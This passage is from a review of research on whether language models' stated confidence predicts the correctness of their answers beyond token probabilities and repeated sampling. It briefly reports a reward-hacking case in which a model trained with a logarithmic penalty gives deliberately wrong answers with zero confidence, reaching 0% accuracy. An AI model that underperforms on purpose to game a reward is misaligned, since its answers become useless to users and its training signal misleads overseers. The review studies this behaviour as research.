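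He applied the screen to 20 models that answered 452 two-option questions and then chose whether to keep or withdraw each answer. The screen classified 15 models as Valid. It classified DeepSeek-R1 as Invalid because the model withdrew 95% of its right answers. The other four were Indeterminate, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, which kept 23 of its 24 wrong answers. That looks like blanket confidence, but 24 errors are too few to certify it. Certification requires at least 35 errors, or 139 if the model keeps exactly 95% of them.

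The verdicts can change with the sample of questions and the cutoff for "high" confidence. When Cacioli screened random halves of the questions, only 6 of the 20 models got their original verdict at least 90% of the time. On a confidence scale of 0 to 100, a cutoff of 50 made 24 of 33 models Invalid, since almost all their answers were above it, while a cutoff between 90 and 95 made most Valid. He also settled the final rules on the same data, so they still need a test on new data.

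A signal can pass the screen without adding information. If "80%" counts as high and "60%" as low, the 80/60 report gives low confidence to 67% of errors and 43% of right answers. It is comfortably Valid but adds zero bits of information beyond the yes-or-no answer. The screen has no baseline, so it can only rule out signals not worth putting into the regression.

### Reading a study

These checks cover most of what can go wrong:

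- Find the baseline and consider what cheap information it leaves out, especially the answer itself and the difficulty of the question.
- Check that the study compares the baseline with the baseline plus the report. Separate scores for each don't answer the question.
- Look for the size of the gain on answers that the researchers did not use for fitting. A p-value is not enough.
- Count the errors as well as the questions, and check how many answers come from the same question.
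- See how the researchers marked the answers and what they did with refusals and unreadable replies.
- Look at the spread of the reports. If nearly all are 95 or 100, the way of asking may be at fault.
- If the study concludes that the model has separate knowledge of its errors, ask how noisy the baseline was and whether a better measurement of it would have removed the gain.

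## Does stated confidence say more about correctness than token probabilities and repeated sampling?

Instead of asking a model how confident it is, a user can read the token probabilities, if the provider reveals them, or ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Kadavath and colleagues worked with probabilities in 2022. In 2023, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues reported in *Just Ask for Calibration* that chat models trained with human feedback could state confidence that was better calibrated than their token probabilities. Many researchers then began to ask models to state their confidence as a number, partly because token probabilities weren't always available. When Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) compared ways of deciding which factual answers to show in *I-CALM*, they could use token probabilities for only one of their three models.

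Better calibration doesn't show that a model's stated confidence adds anything to token probabilities and repeated sampling. To test that, researchers have to use all three signals together to predict whether an answer is correct.

### Stated confidence next to reasoning and votes

Boubnovski Martell and colleagues did this with signals that anyone can compute from text. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B each answered about 200 questions from three exams: MedQA (medical licensing questions), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and MMLU-Pro. They wrote five separate chains of reasoning per question without seeing the answer options. A second model, the proposer, wrote its own lists of possible answers, and a third model judged which of these matched the correct answer. Three answering models, three exams and two different proposers made 18 settings.

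The researchers then computed three groups of measures, which they call channels:

- Coverage is how often the proposer's lists contained the right answer. It uses nothing that the answering model wrote.
- Geometry is how close the reasoning came to one of the proposed answers. The researchers cut each chain of reasoning into overlapping windows of 30 words and turned each window into an embedding, a long list of numbers that puts texts of similar meaning near each other. They measured the distance from the next-to-last window to every proposal, because the last one often just repeats the answer. This group also includes how the five chains split their votes, so it contains a form of self-consistency.
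- Verbalization is stated confidence. The model saw its own reasoning and gave a whole number from 0 to 100, once per chain. The researchers used the average, the minimum and the spread.

The likelihood-ratio test described in the previous section was used to check whether each group of measures added predictive value to the other two. Coverage did in all 18 settings, geometry in 16 and stated confidence in 6. A useless measure would pass about once in 18 tests, so six is more than expected by chance, although the tests aren't fully independent because settings that differ only in the proposer share the same questions and model. On held-out questions, adding stated confidence to coverage and geometry lowered the median AUROC from 0.80 to 0.78. Stated confidence helped most for Claude on MedQA, where it raised the AUROC from 0.81 to 0.86 with one proposer and from 0.84 to 0.86 with the other.

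This was a hard test, however, because the judge had the answer key when it checked the proposals, so coverage measures a question's difficulty using information that an ordinary user doesn't have. Compared with geometry alone, adding stated confidence raised the AUROC in nine settings, left it unchanged in four and lowered it in five. The samples were also small. With 200 questions, a gain has to reach about 0.014 bits per answer to be significant if each group enters the regression as a single score.

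In a separate check using the exams' own answer options, the researchers compared geometry alone with geometry plus stated confidence. The last column shows how much a model's reports about the same question varied across repeated queries.

| Exam and model | AUROC of stated confidence alone | Gain in AUROC over geometry | Spread of repeated reports (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, Gemini | 0.751 | 0.002 | 6.4 |
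| MedQA, Claude | 0.787 | 0.017 | 5.5 |
| GPQA, Gemini | 0.628 | 0.055 | 7.4 |
| GPQA, Claude | 0.580 | 0.006 | 12.7 |
| MMLU-Pro, Gemini | 0.633 | 0.016 | 1.1 |
| MMLU-Pro, Claude | 0.738 | 0.112 | 2.1 |

The first and last rows are the pair from the previous section. Boubnovski Martell and colleagues suggest that confidence adds most when a competent model gives steady reports. That fits Claude's two extremes, but Gemini's reports on MMLU-Pro were the steadiest of all and added only 0.016. The strength of the baseline is a simpler explanation. In the paper's other tests, geometry had an AUROC of about 0.82 for Gemini on MedQA but only 0.62 to 0.64 for Claude on MMLU-Pro, which left much more room for improvement with Claude. Six settings are too few to decide between these explanations.

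### Telling right from wrong samples of one question

A user who has drawn ten samples of the same question doesn't need to hear that the question is hard. She needs to know which samples to trust. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, tested whether a model's confidence can help with that. They sample several chains of reasoning, get a confidence c for each, and let the samples vote with weights

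weight of sample i = exp(cᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(cⱼ / T)

The temperature T controls how much confidence affects the vote. Suppose three sampled answers are Monroe, with a confidence of 0.3 each, and two are Jefferson, with 0.8 each. Monroe wins a plain vote. With T = 0.5, each Jefferson answer has about 2.7 times the weight of each Monroe answer, so Jefferson wins. With T = 5, the weights are nearly equal and Monroe wins. The researchers chose T for each model and type of confidence using a tenth of their data.

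The experiments used nine open models with 2 to 123 billion parameters and four collections of mathematics and reasoning questions. The table shows how many plain votes it took on average to match ten weighted ones.

| Type of confidence | Calibration error after rescaling | Within-question discrimination | Plain samples needed | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 11.1 | 10% |
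| Stated, 0–100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 14.4 | 30% |
| Token probability of the whole response | 0.090 | 59.0% | 14.6 | 31% |
| P(True) | 0.030 | 62.3% | 18.6 | 46% |

The plain vote already uses the samples, so any saving must come from information that the votes lack. This is good evidence that a model's assessment of its own samples adds something to repeated sampling. The assessment requires the model to read only about 20 extra tokens and write one per sample. With ten samples, though, P(True) improved accuracy by only 1.1% in relative terms, and the stated number from 0 to 100 by only 0.4%. P(True) is also a probability that the experimenter reads off, not something the model writes. The stated number saved no more than the token probability did, and the experiment doesn't show whether using both would save more.

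The best-calibrated confidence scores were the least useful for weighting votes among sampled answers. Taubenfeld and colleagues explain this with a hypothetical model that gets easy questions right 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time. If it assigns 95% confidence to every answer on easy questions and 5% on hard ones, it is perfectly calibrated and has a high AUROC. But all sampled answers to the same question then have the same confidence, so weighting the vote by confidence doesn't change the result.

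Their within-question discrimination leaves out this kind of success. It is the share of pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer to the same question, in which the right answer has the higher confidence. Guessing would score 50%, and stated confidence scored 56%. That advantage is small, but voting adds up small advantages. In another of their examples, a model choosing between two answers is right 60% of the time. A plain vote needs 40 samples to be right 90% of the time, but fewer than ten are enough if right answers get twice the weight of wrong ones.

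### When every sample repeats the same error

Weighting can't help if no sample is right. In that case the votes may also be unanimous, and agreement will look like certainty.

In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) found that stated confidence predicted correctness on trivia questions better than repeated sampling did. They gave DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 100 questions and dropped one whose official answer was disputed. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Sonnet, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement with three further samples. All three further samples repeated the mistake in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight.

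Those few unanimous errors largely explain the low scores. A wrong answer with full agreement can at best tie with a right answer, and AUROC counts a tie as half. Four of DeepSeek's nine errors were unanimous, so agreement could not have had an AUROC above (5 + 4 × ½) / 9 = 0.78, even if the other five had all ranked below every right answer.

The comparison is fragile because DeepSeek made only nine errors. Each accounts for a ninth of the AUROC, or 0.11, so stated confidence's lead of 0.19 is equivalent to less than two errors. Four of the nine errors were unanimous, which is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from 14% to 79%. The study shows that unanimous errors happen and that these two models' stated confidence was informative, but not how large the lead would be on other questions.

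It also can't show whether combining confidence and agreement works better than using either alone. A simple average of the two raised DeepSeek's AUROC by 0.017 and lowered Sonnet's by 0.011, and both confidence intervals include zero. A fitted weight might have done better than a fixed one, but Kumaran's rule of ten requires at least ten errors per predictor, and there were only nine.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measured agreement with far more data. In a graduate computer science course, 53 participants drew 50 samples per question from GPT-4.1 models, 265,000 samples in all. The questions came from GPQA Diamond and from AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers. In all twelve combinations of model, prompt and exam, the majority answer was more often right when more samples agreed on it, with rank correlations from 0.20 to 0.59. On GPQA, GPT-4.1 gave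 the same answer in at least 80% of its samples in 77% of cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was about as accurate. Its samples agreed with each other less, but their agreement predicted correctness better.

Some of this agreement had little to do with the content of the answers. When Ding shuffled the answer options of 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini kept choosing the same content for only 35% of them, and GPT-4.1 for 56%. Both models tended to avoid option D, a bias that makes repeated answers agree for a reason unrelated to whether they are correct.

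Ding also compared three signals on 50 GPQA questions, using GPT-4.1 mini. The rank correlation with correctness was 0.31 for agreement, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True). Meyer and colleagues found the reverse order, but Ding's intervals are so wide that the correlations for stated confidence and P(True) could both be zero. Ding's software could read a stated confidence for only 39 of the 50 questions.

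Boubnovski Martell and colleagues found some evidence that stated confidence can identify wrong answers even when no sample reaches the right one. They compared these wrong answers with right answers in six settings. The share of votes distinguished the two little better than chance, with AUROCs from 0.48 to 0.61. The AUROCs were 0.60 to 0.77 for stated confidence and 0.61 to 0.88 for geometry, so confidence was not the only signal that helped.

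The paper puts more weight on a comparison between errors where no sample was correct and errors where at least one was. Vote share was almost always higher for the first kind, while stated confidence hardly distinguished the two. The result for vote share nearly follows from its definition, because any correct sample is a vote against the wrong answer and lowers its share.

### Asking about effort instead

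In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had twelve models answer questions from 38 tasks and then rate their confidence and six other things from 1 to 10. Three of the six concerned competence (effort, ability and understanding), and three concerned feelings and motives (pleasantness, self-esteem and relevance to the model's goals). The categories come from appraisal theory, a branch of psychology about how people evaluate their situations.

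The baseline predicted whether an answer was wrong from the model's confidence rating alone. For open models, adding the effort rating raised McFadden's R² by up to 0.11 on standard tasks and up to 0.14 on hard ones. For proprietary models, single ratings added less than 0.05 on standard tasks but more on hard ones, where, for example, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's rating of its own ability added 0.115. Ratings of pleasantness, self-esteem and goal relevance each added almost nothing.

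On hard tasks, a flexible predictor trained on all seven ratings had a higher AUROC than confidence alone, by an average of 0.11 for proprietary models and 0.17 for open ones. Averaging the ratings made the predictions worse, so a user needs some answers marked right or wrong to learn which ratings to trust. The paper also reports that the best single rating beat confidence by 0.07 to 0.10 on average, but this overstates the advantage because the researchers picked the best rating after seeing the results.

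Effort was usually the best predictor on reasoning tasks, while confidence and ability were more often the best predictors on recall tasks. This is plausible because a longer calculation has more steps that can go wrong, while recalling a false fact takes no more effort than recalling a true one.

Some of the gain might have come from asking any second question, since two noisy readings of the same internal assessment predict better than one, as the previous section showed. A fair comparison for "confidence plus effort" would therefore be confidence asked for twice, or asked for more carefully. Bhattacharyya and colleagues partly tested this on a selection of tasks. Their results suggest that more careful questions about confidence could replace the extra rating for GPT-5.2 mini, but not for Qwen or Llama. When GPT-5.2 mini gave four guesses with a confidence for each, its confidence had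 an AUROC of 0.89, the same as its ability rating. More careful questions also improved the results for Qwen and Llama, but their effort ratings still did much better, with AUROCs of 0.89 and 0.83.

The competence ratings kept most of their predictive value after the researchers controlled for outside estimates of difficulty and for the length of the question and answer, which suggests that the ratings do more than identify hard tasks. The experiment shows that a model can usefully report more than its confidence. But the baseline didn't include token probabilities or repeated samples, so it is unclear whether a user who can already sample repeatedly would gain from asking about effort.

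The ratings were also somewhat useful before the model answered. On hard tasks, Claude could decline to answer after reflecting on one of these qualities. It was right on 35% of the questions it answered after reflecting on its confidence and 39% after reflecting on effort. Gemini 3.0 Flash was right on about 53% in both cases, and rarely declined questions it would have got wrong.

### Why the results differ

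Differences in the baselines explain a good deal of the difference in results. Taubenfeld and colleagues found that confidence improved on votes alone. Boubnovski Martell and colleagues found that it usually didn't improve on a baseline that included votes, geometry and a measure of difficulty based on the answer key. Agreement among the three samples that Meyer and colleagues drew is also a much noisier measure than agreement among Ding's fifty, which makes stated confidence look better in Meyer's comparison. Kumaran's decomposition isolates what confidence adds to token probabilities, which none of these other studies does.

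Difficulty matters because confidence can predict errors by identifying either hard questions or bad answers. Both help in a mixed set of trivia questions. Among sampled answers to a single question, difficulty is constant, and stated confidence predicts correctness only a few points better than chance. Its advantage also shrinks when the baseline includes difficulty. It is a separate question whether a model has any information about its errors beyond the difficulty that other models can also estimate.

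A model's stated confidence depends on how it is requested. Meyer and colleagues asked again for confidence in the same fixed answers, once in different words and once as the probability of being wrong. The reports moved by 4 to 8 points on average, and 4% to 9% of the answers crossed an 80% threshold in either direction, so a user who applied that threshold would have accepted different answers depending on the question. These shifts are better evidence than the fall in Sonnet's AUROC from 0.959 to 0.927 and 0.909, which means little with only eight errors.

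Stated confidence is informative only if it varies. On AIME, GPT-4.1 mini's stated confidence was nearly constant at about 92% in the few cases where Ding's software could read it. Small models are often worse. Gemma 3 4B gave close to the maximum confidence in 98% of its answers to trivia questions. Confidence that barely varies isn't useful whichever baseline it is compared with, so some researchers have tried to train models to state their confidence more informatively.

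### Can training make the report more informative?

In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026), Gemma 3 4B's stated confidence before training separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of only 0.554, where 0.5 is chance. The uncertainty in its first answer token reached 0.701, and a simple classifier using its internal activations reached 0.805. The model evidently contained information about its errors that its stated confidence didn't reflect.

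To create training targets, Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions, counted the correct ones and converted the count into a confidence between 5% and 95%. He calls this count self-consistency, but it measures how often the samples match the answer key, not how often they match each other. Users don't have the answer key, so the count's AUROC of 0.999 is not a baseline available to them.

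Under the plan he had registered in advance, he kept only the questions on which the model's most common answer was right, so that the training would not teach it false answers. Nearly all of the 1,107 remaining questions had a target confidence of 95%, and the model learned to write 95% whatever the question. Its AUROC fell to 0.509 and its accuracy fell from 57% to 50%. Under the plan, this result meant that the project should stop.

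Cacioli then departed from the plan by removing the filter and training on all 2,000 questions. The AUROC on new questions rose to 0.774. As a control, he trained another copy with the same targets assigned to the wrong questions, and its AUROC stayed at 0.501. The successful model almost always stated a confidence of either 95% or 5%. It was right on 77% of the answers it rated at 95% and 22% of those it rated at 5%. For a reader who knows only the model's overall accuracy, each rating carries about 0.23 bits of information about whether the answer is right. That is more than twice the 0.10 bits from the high/low report in the first section, though that report was measured against a stronger baseline.

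This was one unplanned run on one small model, and accuracy again dropped to 50%. The comparison with the first answer token is also loose, because the 0.701 was measured on the original model's answers and the 0.774 on the trained model's. Cacioli compares the two scores but doesn't combine the signals. On MMLU, a general-knowledge exam not used in training, the AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616.

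Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, avoid both repeated sampling and ready-made targets. They let the model answer once, mark the answer as right (y = 1) or wrong (y = 0), and look at the probability qᵢ that the model gives to each possible confidence i from 0 to 100. Training then minimises

loss = Σᵢ qᵢ (y − i/100)²

This is the Brier score, averaged over the numbers the model might have written. Suppose that answers like this one are right with probability p. The expected loss for writing a confidence c, as a fraction, is

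p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term doesn't depend on c, so the model does best by putting all its probability on the number closest to p. A score with this property is a proper scoring rule.

Li and colleagues trained three open models of seven or eight billion parameters on 2,000 multi-step reasoning questions from HotpotQA. The AUROC of stated confidence, averaged over HotpotQA and four other datasets, rose from 0.59 to 0.67 for Llama, from 0.62 to 0.69 for Qwen and from 0.52 to 0.68 for Ministral. Accuracy fell in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, mostly by a few points or less.

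In a further experiment with Llama, the researchers left the language model unchanged and trained only a classifier on its final internal state. The best classifier reached an AUROC of 0.66, compared with 0.67 for the fully trained model. Most of the information was therefore already inside the model, and training mainly got the model to express it in text. In another experiment, the trained Llama model had to state its confidence before it answered, and it still reached 0.64. Most of the information in its stated confidence was available from the question alone, which suggests that the model was largely judging the question's difficulty.

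Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and a reward strengthens the better ones, can train the answer and the confidence together. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), by Damani and colleagues, subtracts the Brier score from the usual reward for a right answer. With y for correctness and c for the stated confidence, as before,

reward = y − (c − y)²

If the model states its true chance p of being right, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This reward increases with p, so the model gets a higher expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating that chance accurately. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents the formula as a direct replacement for rewards that depend only on correctness.

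Other proper scoring rules can favor deliberately wrong answers. With a logarithmic penalty, a model that reports its true probability p of being correct has an expected reward of p minus the binary entropy of p, in nats. This is negative when p is below about 65%, so the model can do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns a reward of exactly zero. Damani and colleagues saw this in a toy task, where the model trained with the logarithmic penalty had perfect calibration and 0% accuracy.

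The model trained with the Brier score was 34.4% accurate on the same task, with a calibration error of only 0.02. But its Brier score was 0.22, and it would have scored 0.226 by stating 34.4% confidence in every answer, so its stated confidence did almost nothing to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

The reward favours informative reports, but only slightly. The average of p² over many answers equals the square of the accuracy plus the variance of p. A model that is right 70% of the time and always says 70% averages a reward of 0.49 per answer, while a model with the same accuracy that can honestly say 90% for half its answers and 50% for the rest averages 0.53. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach by also using the model's stated confidence in its reasoning. Neither formula contains a baseline, so training rewards information that the user could have read from the token probabilities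 just as much as information she could not have got any other way.

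## What does stated confidence track besides correctness?

Kumaran had models rate their confidence in their answers and later gave them a chance to withhold those answers. The ratings predicted which answers a model would withhold much better than they predicted which answers were wrong.

### Rate first, decide later

The design comes from experiments on rodents. An animal smells a mixture of two odours, goes left or right depending on which one dominates, and then either waits for a delayed reward or gives up and starts a new trial. Its willingness to wait is the only measure of confidence that the researchers have. A language model can also state its confidence, so Kumaran measured the rating and the behaviour separately:

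1. The model answers a question.
2. In a separate request, it sees the question and its answer and rates how likely the answer is to be right. It picks one of ten labels from "No chance" to "Almost certain", or writes a number from 0 to 100.
3. In another request, it sees the question and its answer again and decides whether to commit, which means showing the answer to a (fictitious) user, or to abstain and say "I don't know".

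The prompts first mention abstaining in the third step, so the model can't adjust its rating to fit the decision. The standard prompt for that step includes a warning to be cautious, and a neutral version omits it.

Kumaran compared the ratings with token-probability confidence. For multiple-choice questions, this is the probability of the chosen option y after rescaling:

exp(ℓ_y / T) / Σₖ exp(ℓₖ / T)

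Here ℓₖ is the log-probability of option k, and the researcher picks the T that gives the best calibration on a separate set of questions. For the models that answered without reasoning first, T was between 3.4 and 7.8. A T above 1 flattens the probabilities, so values this high mean the raw probabilities were far too extreme.

The four non-reasoning models were GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3 235B. They answered factual questions from SimpleQA, which Kumaran had turned into a four-option test, and science questions from MMLU-Pro. All four abstained more often on wrong answers than on right ones, by 3 to 22 percentage points, but they were not very selective. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o abstained on 85% of its wrong answers and 65% of its right ones. With the neutral prompt, its overall abstention rate fell from 72% to 35%.

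### The decision–truth gap

Each confidence measure now has two targets, and AUROC works for both. The decision–truth gap is the difference:

gap = AUROC for predicting the decision − AUROC for predicting correctness

Both figures come from the same answers. A positive gap means that the measure predicts the model's behaviour better than it predicts the truth.

| Model and questions | Stated confidence: correctness | Stated confidence: decision | Token probability: correctness | Token probability: decision |
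|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA (number) | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Gemma 3, SimpleQA (label) | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 4, SimpleQA (label) | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 3, MMLU-Pro (number) | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.67 |

With four reasoning models included, the mean gap for stated confidence was +0.16 across 46 combinations of model, questions, prompt and rating format. For token probabilities, the mean gap across 23 combinations was indistinguishable from zero, although GPT-4o and Gemma 3 had clear gaps on SimpleQA. The 46 combinations are far from independent, because they come from only eight models and many reuse the same ratings with a different decision prompt. But the pattern held for both prompts and both rating formats.

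Some of the gap may arise because the two requests are similar. In both, the model judges a finished answer, whereas token probabilities come from the moment of answering. Two judgments of the same answer in nearly the same setting should agree fairly well, whatever they are based on.

### Two explanations of the gap

A gap can arise even if a rating contains only an assessment of correctness. Suppose the model with the high/low report from the first section abstains on every answer it marked "low". The report alone has an AUROC of 0.69 for correctness and 1 for the decision to abstain, because it determines that decision, so the gap is 0.31.

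Kumaran therefore distinguishes two accounts of stated confidence. In both, the model abstains when its stated confidence falls below a threshold. In the truth-only account, stated confidence is the model's evidence that the answer is right plus some noise. In the commitment account, it is that evidence plus a disposition to commit that is unrelated to correctness.

A simplified example of the commitment account shows how a report can go beyond token probabilities and still add no information about the truth. Suppose token probabilities capture all the evidence, and stated confidence starts at 1 and gains a point each for strong evidence and a strong disposition. The model commits if its stated confidence is at least 2.

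| Token probability | Disposition to commit | Stated confidence | Answers | Share right | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | strong | 3 | 250 | 80% | commit |
| high | weak | 2 | 250 | 80% | commit |
| low | strong | 2 | 250 | 60% | commit |
| low | weak | 1 | 250 | 60% | abstain |

Stated confidence is weakly related to correctness. Answers rated 3 are right 80% of the time and those rated 1 are right 60% of the time, which gives an AUROC of 0.59. Once the token probability is known, the rating adds no information about correctness, because answers with the same token probability are right equally often whatever their rating. The rating does add information about whether the model will commit, which a low token probability leaves uncertain. Averaged over all answers, it adds 0.5 bits about that decision.

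Residualisation, which subtracts the part of stated confidence that token probability predicts, detects this pattern. The residual is +0.5 for a strong disposition and −0.5 for a weak one. It predicts the decision with an AUROC of 0.83 but predicts correctness only at chance, with an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

### What remains after removing token probabilities

Kumaran's real residuals look similar, though less extreme. For the labelled ratings of the non-reasoning models, the residual had a median AUROC of 0.64 for the decision and 0.49 for correctness. In the reverse test, he removed from the token probabilities what the labels predicted, and the remainder still had a median AUROC of 0.69 for correctness and 0.63 for the decision. Also controlling for the difficulty of the SimpleQA questions barely changed how well the labels' residual predicted the decision.

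He concludes in favour of the commitment account because, he argues, noise would predict neither target. But the truth-only account, as he describes it, doesn't imply that. If the model abstains whenever evidence plus noise falls below a threshold, the noise helps determine the decision and will predict it. Renaming the second column in the example "noise in the model's estimate" would change none of the numbers.

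The noise would be unrelated to the decision only if it affected just the written rating. The experiment is evidence against this, because the rating and the decision came from separate requests and still shared something that token probabilities lacked. They could share a disposition to commit, or a mistaken but stable belief that certain answers are right. Telling the model before the rating that errors have especially serious consequences could help distinguish these explanations, since this shouldn't change its belief about the truth but might change its readiness to commit.

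The distinction between a disposition and a stable mistake hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether the answer is right, because neither helps to identify right answers.

The residual AUROCs for correctness are also somewhat too low, because computing the residual subtracts a multiple of the token probability from the rating. If the ratings are all the same, the residual ranks answers in reverse order of token probability. Nearly all of Gemma 4's numerical ratings on MMLU-Pro were 100, and the residual had an AUROC of 0.22 for correctness. Token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.79, so exactly reversing their order would give 0.21. Ratings with ten labels have a milder form of the same problem, since the residual reverses the order only among answers with the same label. Kumaran takes the values below 0.5 as strong evidence against the truth-only account, but the method itself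 produces at least some of them. The problem also lowers the AUROC for the decision wherever token probabilities predict it, so it doesn't explain why the residual predicts decisions.

Regressions that include all the measures at once avoid this problem. For the non-reasoning models, each form of stated confidence contributed a median of about 2% of the explained variation in correctness by itself, while token probabilities contributed 42% to 87%. For GPT-4o on SimpleQA, all the measures together provided about 0.13 bits of information about whether each answer was correct, and each of the two ratings contributed about 0.0003 bits of that.

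The 2% slightly understates what stated confidence adds to token probabilities. The regression contained both labels and numbers, so anything they both add is attributed to neither. The two exceptions were both on MMLU-Pro, where the labels contributed 13% for Gemma 3 and 11% for Qwen.

When the target was the model's decision to answer or decline, the better of the two ratings contributed a median of 34% by itself. A developer who wants to predict when a model will decline therefore has good reason to collect ratings even if she already has token probabilities.

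### Reasoning models are different

The argument assumes that token probability measures the model's evidence well. That is plausible when the model picks an option immediately. But a reasoning model first writes a long chain of thought, and by the time it reaches the answer it has often settled on one option, so that option's probability is close to 1. Any doubts are spread through the reasoning.

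Kumaran tried to get around this by cutting off the reasoning at 95% of its length and asking for the current answer. On hard questions from SuperGPQA, a graduate-level exam, this cutoff was too early and the probabilities were almost useless, so he used the end of the reasoning instead. He had usable token probabilities for seven combinations of model and question set, including one with free-form answers from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions.

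| Model and questions | AUROC of stated confidence | AUROC of token probability | Explained variation in correctness that only stated confidence provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, SimpleQA | 0.64 | 0.69 | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, MMLU-Pro | 0.68 | 0.74 | 94% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, SuperGPQA | 0.63 | 0.58 | 87% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Humanity's Last Exam | 0.62 | 0.55 | 64% |
| Qwen 3, SimpleQA | 0.54 | 0.56 | 12% |
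| Qwen 3, MMLU-Pro | 0.70 | 0.54 | 97% |
| Qwen 3, SuperGPQA | 0.64 | 0.56 | 91% |

Stated confidence was better at telling right answers from wrong ones in four of the seven cases. In all but one, it also accounted for most of the variation in correctness that the regression explained. Non-reasoning models showed the opposite result. For Qwen on SuperGPQA, stated confidence added about 0.06 bits of information per answer beyond the token probability, which is small but over half as much as the high/low report.

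The last column probably makes stated confidence look more informative than it is. For Gemini on MMLU-Pro, token probabilities ranked the answers better than the ratings did, yet alone they explained only about 6% of what both measures explained together. This is likely because most of the probabilities were very close to 1. The difference between 0.99 and 0.999 may help rank answers, but it barely affects a regression on the probability itself. A regression on the log odds would have been a fairer test.

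The decision–truth gap was just as large for reasoning models, with a median of +0.16 and a positive value in 15 of 16 combinations. After Kumaran removed what correctness and token probability could explain, the ratings kept a median of 87% of their ability to predict the decision. These results show that reasoning models' ratings predict their decisions well, but not that the remaining predictive ability is unrelated to the truth, because token probability is a poor measure of evidence here and may have missed some real evidence.

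### What happens inside the model

The earlier study by Kumaran and colleagues helps explain why stated confidence and token probabilities differ. As the first section described, Gemma 3 27B assesses its answer just after giving it, stores the assessment there and retrieves it when asked for a rating. The researchers also intervened just before the answer, where activations produce the probabilities for its first token, but none of these interventions affected the rating.

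Interventions after the answer changed the model's stated confidence. When the researchers replaced the internal representation of the answer with an average over other trials, high confidence ratings dropped to the lowest label. Restoring the original activations at the line break after the answer brought back part of the confidence, even though the answer's representation was still replaced. The rating therefore depends on an evaluation that follows the answer and is separate from the process that chose it. In non-reasoning models, the rating was mostly no better a guide to correctness than token probabilities, even though a later evaluation can catch an error.

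Kumaran later trained two simple classifiers, or probes, on the activations of Gemma 4 31B after it had answered but before it saw the request to commit or abstain. One predicted whether the answer was right and reached an AUROC of 0.66, no better than the model's ratings and token probabilities combined. The other predicted whether the model would commit or abstain and reached 0.94, compared with about 0.82 for the combined measures. A probe at the end of the question reached only 0.68 for this decision, so most of the information about it appeared only after the answer.

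The two probes used almost perpendicular directions in activation space (cosine −0.01). The answers formed two clusters along the decision direction. The smaller cluster held 15.7% of them, close to the 15.3% on which the model later abstained. Whether the model would abstain was apparently almost settled before it had the option.

The difference between 0.94 and 0.66 is not very surprising, though. The model computes its decision from its own activations, so the activations should contain most of what determines that decision. Whether the answer is right also depends on facts about the world that the model may not have learned.

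### Changing the decision from inside

Probes show only that information is present. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) used steering to test whether models act on it. Steering means adding a chosen pattern to a model's activations while it runs. They gave Gemma 3 27B four-option questions with "abstain" as a fifth option. They computed the pattern by taking the mean activations over 25 trials on which the model strongly preferred an answer to abstaining, then subtracting the mean over 25 trials on which that preference was weak.

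The model abstained on 66.5% of questions at the strongest setting towards low confidence and on 7.0% at the strongest setting towards high confidence. Its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7% between the two settings, which implies that the additional answers were right about half the time.

The effect is large, but the way the researchers built the pattern partly explains it. They ranked trials by the margin

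m = (highest probability among the four answers) − (probability of abstaining)

so the pattern includes the preference for answering over abstaining, and adding it should shift the model towards answering. The experiment demonstrates that this internal preference controls behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the preference is an estimate of correctness.

The same study found that stated confidence helped predict abstention in all four models tested, even after accounting for token probabilities and question difficulty, though it was worse at separating right from wrong answers. The researchers suggested that models might be able to detect errors that token probabilities don't reveal. Kumaran's later residuals make that explanation less likely for these models, because the extra part of stated confidence hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

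He also ran a more specific steering experiment on Gemma 4. He computed one direction v from answers with high and low stated confidence and another, u, from answers with high and low token probability, and then removed the overlap:

v′ = v − (v · u / |u|²) u

This is residualisation applied to activations. Pushing the model along v′ towards low confidence made it abstain more often. Pushing it the other way had a smaller effect, perhaps because Gemma 4 already rarely abstained. The part of u that didn't overlap with v also changed the decision. Stated confidence therefore corresponds to an internal state that can influence what the model does, separately from its token probabilities. The experiment can't show whether that state is a disposition or a mistaken belief, since either would affect the decision. Kumaran didn't repeat the experiment on Gemma 3, where the two directions overlapped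 too much to separate.

### Confidence that ignores the answer

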